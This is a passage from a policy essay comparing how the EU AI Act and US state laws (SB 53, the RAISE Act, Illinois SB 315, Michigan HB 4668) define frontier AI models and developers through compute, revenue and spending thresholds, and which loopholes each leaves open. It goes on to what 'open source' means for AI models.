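- Update the thresholds and the counting standards regularly.

Casper and colleagues count so much because developers will otherwise move work into whatever category is exempt. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek said cost less than $6 million. They object that this figure left out the cost of training R1, a stronger DeepSeek model that V3 had learned from. They object for the same reason to the Frontier Model Forum's accounting advice, which would count only end-to-end training and ignore discarded branches.

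| Work | European Commission, for the 10^25 threshold | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to add abilities | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning only to make a model refuse criminal requests | Counted, because it changes the weights | Not counted |
| Private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Counted | Counted |
| Failed runs that leave nothing in the final model | Apparently not counted | Counted |
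| Training a teacher model for distillation | Not counted | Counted, unless it is someone else's open model |
| Testing for national security risks | Not counted | Not counted |

I think the Commission is right to exclude failed runs, at least if the purpose is to predict what a model can do. Engineers may learn something from an abandoned run, but it adds nothing to the model's weights, and counting it would make a clumsy developer's model look more capable than a skilful one's. I think the Commission is wrong to exclude the training of teacher models. A model trained from a strong teacher gains much of the teacher's ability, so leaving out the teacher's training makes the total a worse guide to what the finished model can do.

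Casper and colleagues are also right to worry that a developer just under a threshold could stay there by cutting back on the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Exempting that training from the compute count would remove this incentive, but companies could then describe ordinary improvements as safety measures. Casper and colleagues would therefore require companies to justify each exemption in their itemised reports.

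Publicly available synthetic data is another loophole. The Commission does not count the computing power used to generate it, because such data may be impossible to tell from other public data. A developer could therefore generate data, publish it, and then train on it without counting that computing power. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count any synthetic data the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months, but the Commission's rules have no such provision.

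A separate cost threshold would catch other ways of avoiding the "frontier" label. Generating training data by machine takes a lot of compute but costs much less than paying people to write it, which takes none. A company could mix the two kinds of data to stay below either threshold alone, but would find it harder to stay below both.

Developers must also decide when to stop counting. The European Commission treats all versions that a company develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the company sells them under different names. If a model takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train before release and its developer later uses another 2 × 10^24 to improve it, the total passes 10^25 only after release. The Commission expects developers to watch for this throughout a model's life, but the recital on which it bases its counting rules refers to work that enhances a model "prior to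 deployment". A developer could therefore argue that later training doesn't count.

The same rule can delay a company's duties. A version released today may come from a pre-training run whose first version reached the market before August 2025. It then legally counts as an old model, and its developer may have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission acknowledges that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release is a new model.

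### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, had found 24 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024. Many companies do not publish their training compute, so these counts depend partly on estimates. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) used a forecasting model that gave 23 for the same date and projected the totals to 2028. The table gives the paper's median projections, with the intermediate figures for 10^25 calculated from the paper's yearly growth rates.

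| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | 90% range for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 3 to 11 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 12 to 38 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 27 to 81 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

These are forecasts from April 2025, with wide ranges. On the median figures, California's threshold, which is ten times higher than the EU's, would cover as many models at the end of 2026 as Epoch found above the EU's threshold two years earlier. That gap fits the trend in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which estimates that training compute for leading models doubles roughly every six months, or grows tenfold in about twenty months.

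A category with 81 members in 2028 would be hard to describe as the frontier. France and Germany already wanted to raise the European threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on local companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). In February 2026 a review of the threshold was among the European Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) noted that by April the Commission had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens more models to exceed the threshold within months. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the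 threshold as "currently under review".

### How well compute predicts capability

According to a recital of the AI Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Three developments have made training compute a weaker predictor than it was when legislators chose it.

Developers have learned to use compute more efficiently, so a new model can match an older one with less of it. The usual example is DeepSeek-V3, whose training compute was about a third of the European threshold. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told the law firm Pinsent Masons that many models were probably above the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute".

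The Commission should raise the threshold if it covers too many ordinary models and lower it if it misses capable ones, so no single number can correct both errors. Raising it to 10^26 would relieve many developers whose models are no longer remarkable, but it would also leave DeepSeek-V3 a factor of thirty below the threshold instead of three.

Training compute also leaves out computation at the time of use. A model can often solve a harder problem if it reasons at greater length or makes many attempts and picks the best. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a thousand-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. A hundred attempts of 100,000 tokens each take ten thousand times as much. The results may be very different, but the model's training compute, and so its legal status, stays the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pre-training compute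 as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use have both become more important.

*Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing compute thresholds and finds that none of them imposes duties based on the computing power used to run a model. A developer can therefore deliberately stay under a threshold by relying on more computation at the time of use rather than in training. Pistillo and Villalobos describe this method in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), along with three others: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a small trained model into a larger one. The Commission's counting rules cover much of the reuse and expansion, because a developer that builds on existing weights must include the compute used to train them, but they don't cover a model that becomes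 more capable when its users spend more on running it.

Counting the compute used to run a model would be difficult. Developers do not know before release how much compute users will use, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it for as long as they can pay for the electricity. A law could instead require developers to test their models with generous amounts of compute. This would account for the effect in the risk assessment rather than in the definition, so it would help only with models that the definition already covers.

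Third, newer models do not always take more training compute than older ones. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less to train GPT-5, released that August, than GPT-4.5, released in February. OpenAI had put more effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller base model instead of a bigger pre-training run. GPT-5 still did better on most tests. A compute threshold set between the two models' totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

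Compute still matters. Companies would not keep spending so much on training if it brought them nothing, and among models built with the same generation of methods, the one trained with more compute is usually better. The relationship is weaker across models from different years or models built in different ways, but a fixed legal threshold applies to all of them alike.

### Compute as a first filter

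Defenders of compute thresholds concede most of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* calls them imperfect and insufficient on their own, but also the best tool available for identifying models that may be risky and deserve a closer look. On this view, compute and capability serve different purposes, so it is a mistake to ask which makes the better threshold. Compute gives regulators an easy way to make an initial selection of models, which they then test. Despite its criticisms, *Beyond Training* also accepts compute as a useful way to screen models during training.

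This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover too many models. A threshold that catches some models it shouldn't is still useful if someone can review those models and exempt them. The EU has a procedure for this, at least in law. California has none, and any model that crosses its threshold is automatically "frontier" without an official reviewing it. The argument therefore supports the EU's design better than California's, although SB 53's duties are light enough, especially for smaller companies, that wrongly including a model does limited harm.

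The reply is much weaker for capable models that fall below a threshold, because they are not picked out for closer review. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25, but developers of such models do not have to notify it, so it must learn from another source that the model is unusually capable. That should be possible for a famous release like DeepSeek-V3. Early notice would be most useful for a model that a company has just finished training and has not yet announced, but the Commission is less likely to learn about such a model.

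One proposal is to measure "effective compute", which *Training Compute Thresholds* describes as highly promising. This adjusts the raw total for improvements in method. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the operations, a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 1.2 × 10^25 and cross the European threshold. But somebody has to estimate how much better the new method is, and the answer can differ between tasks. The developer, which knows most about the method, would also have a reason to understate the improvement. Effective compute would track capability more closely than raw compute does, but it would lose the simple arithmetic that made compute attractive to legislators.

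I don't see a better trigger than compute for duties that begin before or during training. The case for relying on compute alone is much weaker once the model exists and its developer can measure what it does.

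## Which companies count as frontier developers

A compute threshold classifies models, but only a company can write a safety plan or pay a fine, so frontier laws also have to define which company is responsible for a model. That is easy when one company trains a model from scratch and sells it, but harder when a company downloads another company's model and trains it further, or trains a small model to imitate a large one.

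### California's two tiers

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is also a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

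A company can be a frontier developer before its model exists if it has started training and intends to pass the threshold. It also seems to keep the status permanently, because the definition includes any company that "has trained" a frontier model. Its "large" status can change each year with its revenue.

All frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a frontier model, with facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who report serious dangers. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments, and regularly tell the state about risks from using their models internally. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the law does not specify what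 standards a framework must contain, but requires the company to follow its own framework.

Legislators raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million late in the process to answer the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). They also removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covers.

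Some small companies count as large developers because the law includes the income of their "affiliates". An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A laboratory with almost no income would count as large if a big retailer owned it. The law firm Steptoe warns in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that affiliates could include major investors. That depends on whether the investor controls the company, and SB 53 does not say how large a stake amounts to control.

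Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies are frontier developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier laws, reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. By that count, SB 53 covered two companies. But in December 2025 Anthropic had published a framework for complying with the law, so it evidently considered itself covered or expected to be.

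### New York, Illinois and Michigan

New York adopted the same definitions through a longer process. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it that December and signed negotiated amendments on 27 March 2026.

The original text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted a model as a frontier model if it used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its own computing cost more than $5 million. The duties applied to "large developers", companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. Universities were exempt for academic research.

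The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), copies California's definitions almost word for word. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the cost test and the distillation clause are gone. The definitions also no longer deal with sales. Under the original act, a company that bought all the rights to a frontier model took over the seller's duties. The amended text defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model, so a company that only buys one does not seem to qualify.

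Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The revenue test matters more in Illinois because large frontier developers there must pay for an independent audit every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this duty a significant step beyond the other two states. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says audits start in 2028, or within 90 days of a company becoming a large frontier developer.

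Michigan's HB 4668 uses spending thresholds instead of a compute threshold. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill covers a company that spent at least $100 million over the past year and has at least one model that cost $5 million or more. CSIS, which reads both figures as computing costs, suspects that the drafters set the second figure low enough to cover DeepSeek-R1, a strong model that reportedly cost about $6 million.

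| Law or bill | Model trigger | Company test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Has trained or begun to train such a model; more duties above $500 million revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, original | More than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Replaced in March 2026 |
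| New York RAISE Act, amended | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | $5 million spent on one model | $100 million spent in the past year | A bill, not close to approval in mid-2026 |

A federal law could replace all of these. CSIS notes that the White House's March 2026 recommendations ask Congress to override state AI laws it considers burdensome. Drafts of such a law include the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, but Congress has enacted neither, so no federal statute yet defines a frontier developer.

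### What revenue and spending leave out

A revenue test measures how easily a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's models are. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. If a company like that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, California would treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a risk framework, though a spending test would cover it. Gluck observes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that California's revenue test could therefore reach a different group of companies from New York's original spending test.

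Spending tests have a different weakness: they can miss a developer that spends less because it is efficient. They also need accounting rules. New York's original act counted only the final training run, priced at the average published US rate for renting computing power when training began. This made the figure easier to check but left out failed runs and experiments, which often account for much of a project's cost.

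Unlike a fixed compute threshold, a cost test has the advantage of adjusting as computing gets cheaper, without an amendment to the law. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. If the rent falls to $1 an hour, the same run costs about $70 million, and a developer has to use more than 1.4 × 10^26 operations to spend $100 million. Under a law that requires developers to pass both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, as New York's first did, the effective compute threshold therefore rises. New York gave up this automatic adjustment when it adopted California's definitions.

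### The case for regulating companies instead of models

All three state laws start with a model and use revenue only to distinguish among the companies responsible for it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by policy analyst Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes starting with the company instead. Its sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties would apply to the company's risky activities as a whole.

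Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly argue that companies change more slowly than models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Legislators who try to keep up with such changes have to understand new training methods. Tracking which companies are spending billions of dollars on AI is much easier, and Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has only five to ten frontier developers.

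A company-based law also avoids the question of when a modified model counts as a new one. SB 53 requires a new report for each "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and it leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in its systems, whether or not it calls the latest version a new model.

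Some dangers come from how a company operates rather than from any particular model. A company might fail to protect a powerful algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also run dozens of small models that each fall below a compute threshold but together are as dangerous as one large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as whole institutions because a bank's failures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory.

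They also object to laws that apply only to models with proven dangerous capabilities, because such laws would give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities. The public currently depends on developers to find them.

SB 53, which became law less than three months after their paper, partly matches what they proposed. As a possible intermediate step, they describe a mixed design that covers a company once it trains one large model but imposes duties about the company's conduct. SB 53's frameworks must cover internal governance and the security of unreleased weights, both matters of company conduct. But the frameworks apply only to frontier models, so a large developer does not have to say how it protects an algorithm it has not yet used in one.

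#### Objections

One objection to a spending limit is that companies could split themselves up to stay under it. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example in banking, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. Their reply is convincing if the law is drafted carefully. California adds affiliates together when it measures revenue, but its definition of a frontier developer does not mention affiliates. New York's amended act is safer because it defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert.

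A more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend far less than the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't have a very good answer, though they argue that the leading companies would still need special supervision. The California Legislature accepted the same limitation when it passed SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

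The Institute for Law & AI took the opposite side in its April 2025 comments on California's plans. It preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer, because it thought a threshold should be measurable and correlate with the risk in question. A company with a billion-dollar budget is trying to build something powerful but may not have succeeded.

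The sample clause also has vague terms. It covers research that aims at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company whose engineers and chips serve both an advertising business and an AI laboratory would also have to decide how much of their cost to include. These problems are probably manageable at a billion dollars, because the largest developers exceed that figure on any reasonable accounting. They would be much worse at Michigan's $100 million, where more companies would be close to the line.

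### Companies that build on somebody else's model

Many companies fine-tune open-weight models that others trained. SB 53 is unclear about whether the compute used to train the original model counts toward such a company's total.

The law can be read two ways on whether a company becomes a frontier developer by fine-tuning somebody else's frontier model. Its definition of a frontier model counts the compute for the original training run together with that for any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If that total also decides who is a frontier developer, a company that adds a little training to a model already above 10^26 FLOP becomes one. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to a model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold, and a company that downloads a model has not, in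 the ordinary sense, used the compute that somebody else used to train it.

According to Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, the statute seems to require the cumulative count. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen, a family of mostly open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen to answer customers' questions, it might count as a large frontier developer, since its revenue is far above $500 million. It would then have to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, even though its business is renting out accommodation.

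Fine-tuning a Qwen model is unlikely to make Airbnb a frontier developer yet. The largest general-purpose open-weight model in the Qwen3 generation, from 2025, uses 22 billion parameters on each token, and Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. The formula C ≈ 6ND puts its training compute at about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of California's threshold of 10^26, so Airbnb would have to use the other 95% itself to reach the threshold. The problem will arise when companies start to fine-tune open-weight models that are already above 10^26 FLOP.

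Curl also describes the opposite danger. Application developers such as Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, could take a model that another company has trained and add a smaller amount of training. If only their own compute counted, they could offer models at or near the frontier with little oversight.

Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It confirmed this in March 2026 after users noticed the connection. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of Composer 2's total compute. Moonshot's published figures (32 billion parameters used on each token and about 30 trillion training tokens) imply roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5. If Robinson's fraction is right, Composer 2 took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, including about 1.8 × 10^25 from Cursor.

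On these rough figures, Composer 2 is not a frontier model under California law even on the cumulative count, because the total is about a quarter of the threshold. Cursor also did most of the training, so this is not a case of a company making light changes to someone else's model.

The narrower reading of SB 53 fits the words "the person has used" better, but it means that no one has to report on some frontier models. If a company lightly fine-tunes a model already above 10^26 FLOP, the result is still a frontier model, but the company is not a frontier developer, and the original developer has no duty to report on a version it did not make. Under this reading, two sister companies could also avoid being frontier developers by splitting the training of one model so that neither used 10^26 operations itself.

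As a compromise, Curl proposes counting all the compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would include Google and Microsoft and leave out Airbnb. He concedes that this line would have its own ambiguities. Cursor, for example, sells a programming tool but also trains models on a large scale. Curl would leave the change to California's Department of Technology, but the department can only recommend it to the Legislature.

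California's vetoed SB 1047 covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model only if the fine-tuning itself took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under a similar rule, Airbnb could fine-tune any base model into a customer-service assistant without becoming a frontier developer, as long as the fine-tuning stayed below that threshold.

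### The European one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version, with legal duties of its own, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission offers this fraction as an indication of when a change is significant. If the original model poses systemic risk, the new provider takes on the duties of the strictest tier.

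Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, shows how the European and Californian rules differ:

- In the EU, a company becomes a provider if it adds more than a third of 3.8 × 10^25, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.
- In California, on the cumulative count, it becomes a frontier developer if it adds more than 10^26 − 3.8 × 10^25, or 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.
- In California, if only its own compute counts, it has to add more than 10^26 FLOP.

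| Compute added to the base model | Total | New provider in the EU? | Frontier developer in California, counting all compute? | Frontier developer in California, counting only its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^25 | No | No | No |
| 2 × 10^25 | 5.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No |
| 7 × 10^25 | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.48 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The EU's rule is stricter than California's for this base model, but not for every model. If the base model had taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, any fine-tuning would make a company a frontier developer in California, because California counts compute cumulatively. The company would have to add more than 4 × 10^25 FLOP before the EU's rule applied to it. The EU's rule therefore exempts a company like Airbnb however large the base model is.

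The EU's AI Act would also cover Cursor if the company offers Composer 2 in Europe. According to Robinson, Cursor added about three times the compute of the base model, well above the one third that the Commission requires. The total of about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the EU's 10^25 threshold, so the Act would presume that Composer 2 poses systemic risk, but California would not class it as a frontier model.

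Fine-tuners often cannot find out how much compute the original model took, which Curl points out makes California's cumulative count hard for companies and regulators to apply. Under the Commission's rules, a company that neither knows the figure nor can estimate it uses a substitute threshold: a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not. For Llama 3.1 405B, the substitute is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of what the threshold would be if the company knew the true total. Fine-tuners therefore have a good reason to find out the total, and they will favour base models whose developers publish their compute.

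The one-third rule can miss gradual change. If six companies in turn each added 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to Llama 3.1 405B, each building on the previous version, the last version would have taken 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in total, nearly three times the original. No company would have added a third, so none would become a provider under the test. California's cumulative count would cover the sixth company. Such a chain is unlikely at this scale because each step would cost millions of dollars, but it is easier to imagine with small models.

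### Why distillation escapes a compute test

Unlike fine-tuning, which starts from a model's weights, distillation needs only the model's answers. A developer asks a strong "teacher" model many questions and trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce its answers. The student needs far less training because it builds on what the teacher has already learned.

Suppose a teacher model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 400 billion parameters on each token. It generates two trillion tokens of answers, which takes about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student model with 30 billion parameters on those answers takes another 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fiftieth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The law counts the training of a "preceding foundation model" that the developer modifies, but the student is a new model with its own weights, so the teacher's training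 does not seem to count.

Curl warns that a developer could avoid SB 53 by training a large model (the teacher) and releasing only a small one distilled from it (the student). The company would still be a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, and if it were large, it would have to assess the risks of using the teacher internally. But it could release the student without a transparency report, because the student is not a frontier model. A different company that distilled the teacher through the first company's public service would have no duties under SB 53 unless it had trained a frontier model of its own.

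New York's original clause was meant to close this gap, and CSIS thinks legislators probably added it because of DeepSeek-R1, which appeared in January 2025. But the clause would almost certainly not have covered R1, because it applied only to models distilled from a model that had itself been trained with more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing, and probably no such model existed at the end of 2024. The clause also defined distillation as a "supervised learning technique" that trains a smaller model on a larger one. That definition excluded a model as large as the one it learned from, and arguably also a model trained by reinforcement learning on another model's scores.

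Lawmakers do not appear to have explained why they dropped the clause. CSIS suggests they saw the difficulty of naming one technique in a statute, since developers may find other ways to make small models powerful. A simpler explanation is that the clause was dropped along with nearly everything else that differed from California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendments as bringing the two laws closer together, which makes compliance easier for companies operating in both states. As a result, no US state in the table now has a rule in force, or about to take effect, that covers a model because of its teacher model.

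Curl suggests that California may need to add the teacher's compute to the student's. That would cover many distilled models, but someone would have to know which teacher a developer used and how much compute went into training it. A company that has copied a rival's model without permission is unlikely to disclose either fact. The public web also contains a lot of AI-written text, so almost any new model is trained on some output from earlier ones, and lawmakers would have to decide how much of this makes one model another's student.

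### Guidance and enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known official guidance on whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must count the compute used to train that model under SB 53. There was also no publicly known enforcement action that depended on who counts as a frontier developer. In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, still listed which companies to cover among the decisions facing California.

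Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws. Bonta's office can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but it would first have to persuade a court that the company was a frontier developer.

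New York may be able to settle such questions sooner. Its amended act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to carry out the law and includes a section on rulemaking authority. If that authority extends to the definitions, the office could decide by regulation whether the original model's compute counts toward a fine-tuner's total. The regulation would not bind California or Illinois, so the same company could be a frontier developer in one state but not in another, even though the three states' laws use nearly the same words.

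## What "open" can mean for an AI model

Whether a model counts as "open" depends on which parts of it the developer releases and what others are allowed to do with them, whereas "frontier" depends on what the model can do or how much computing power and money went into it. A developer can release most of a model but restrict its use, or release only a few parts and allow almost any use, so two "open" models may have little in common.

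Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, found that people use "open" and "open source" in diverse and confusing ways, often as marketing. They add that the terms tend to blend ideas from open-source software and open science. Open-source software is mainly about what users may do with a program, while open science is about whether other researchers can check and repeat the work.

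### The four freedoms of software

The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that a program's users must have: to run it for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on their changed versions. People usually shorten these to use, study, modify and share.

The Free Software Foundation makes access to source code a precondition for studying and changing a program. Programmers write source code in languages that people can read, and another program, called a compiler, translates it into instructions for a machine. Someone who receives only the machine instructions can run the program but will struggle to understand or alter it.

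The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit founded in 1998, maintains the standard definition of open-source software and approves licences that meet it. According to the OSI's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the software definition requires source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program", so publishing deliberately scrambled code doesn't satisfy it. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) points out that this definition is binary, meaning that a program either is open source or isn't.

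### Why a model does not fit

At first glance, a model's weights resemble a compiled program. They are billions of numbers that nobody can read, and training produces them much as a compiler produces machine instructions. On this analogy, the training data and training code are the source code, so releasing only the weights is like releasing a compiled program without its source code.

The analogy fails because people can modify weights directly. A company that has never seen the original data can train the model further on its own examples, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. The original developer usually does the same, because retraining from scratch would cost far more. If the preferred form for modification is whatever engineers normally start from, weights alone nearly qualify.

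But other changes, and much serious study, require the training data. A researcher who suspects that a model scored well on a test because the questions were in its training data can rarely find out from the weights alone. If a publisher wants its books taken out of a model, there is no reliable way to remove everything the model learned from them without retraining it. *Olmo 3*, an announcement from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), argues that many useful changes have to be made deep in the development process, not only at its end.

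Having the data doesn't make rebuilding a model cheap. Ai2 trained the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on roughly a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba used for the similar-sized Qwen3 32B, which means about 6 trillion. The formula C ≈ 6ND gives:

C ≈ 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour would need about 800,000 hours for this, which would cost $1.6 million. On the same assumptions, repeating the training of Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $53 million. Few people could afford to rebuild a large model even if they had every file, whereas a programmer can usually rebuild a program from its source code for almost nothing.

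### The parts of a model and the rights to use them

A developer can release many different things, and each is useful for something else.

| Part | What it lets other people do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model and train it further |
| Architecture and inference code | Load the weights into a working program |
| Training code | See how the developer trained the model, and repeat the method on other data |
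| Training data | Check what the model learned from, or rebuild it |
| A description of the data | Judge the sources without having the data itself |
| Checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | Study how the model's abilities developed |
| Documentation, such as a technical report and test results | Understand the model's design and known weaknesses |

The licence determines what people may legally do with these parts. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, both written for software, permit almost anything as long as users keep the copyright notice. Some licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same terms. Others, such as the Open Responsible AI Licenses, forbid particular harmful uses. A licence can also exclude competitors. A developer may put the weights under one licence and the data under another.

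*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) calls the range of parts released "completeness" and keeps "openness" for the use of permissive licences, because "openness" has become "a vague and confusing term".

Google has called its Gemma models "open" under two different licences, which shows why the distinction is useful. It released the early versions under its own terms, which banned a list of uses. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced in April that the new generation would have the Apache 2.0 licence. The change gave users more rights but no access to the training data.

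### The Open Source AI Definition

The OSI began a public discussion in 2022 about what open source should mean for AI, and published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition has no legal force, and the OSI does not own the phrase "open source". Lawmakers can use other tests. The EU's AI Act has its own, and the test in US export law is whether something is "published". Still, *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) calls the OSI's definition an influential reference point.

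The definition carries over the four freedoms from software, and specifies that nobody should have to ask permission to use the system. For a machine-learning system, the Open Source Initiative says that people can exercise these freedoms only if the developer provides three things:

- The parameters, including the weights, under terms that the OSI approves.
- The complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data.
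- "Data information", a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

The definition leaves open whether weights need a licence at all, because courts have not settled whether anyone can own them.

Data information is the unusual part, because the developer does not have to publish the data itself. The developer must describe all the data, including any it cannot share, and explain where the data came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. The developer must also list any data that is publicly available or sold by others, and say where to get it.

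Suppose a developer trains a model on Wikipedia, a newspaper archive it bought, and hospital records. The developer would have to say where to download the copy of Wikipedia it used and who sells the archive. It could keep the hospital records private, but it would have to describe what they contain and how it processed them.

The same requirements apply to weights on their own. A developer may call them "Open Source weights" only if it also supplies the data information and the code used to produce them. Most open-weight models therefore do not have open source weights in the OSI's sense, although the two phrases sound interchangeable.

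### Whether the definition is too weak or too strict

Most of the criticism concerns data. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* reports that several critics object that the definition does not require data to be released. The OSI acknowledges in *Explaining the concept of Data information* that this part of the definition caused "a heated debate". In October 2024 the Free Software Foundation took the stricter position that a machine-learning application is free only if its training data also respects the four freedoms.

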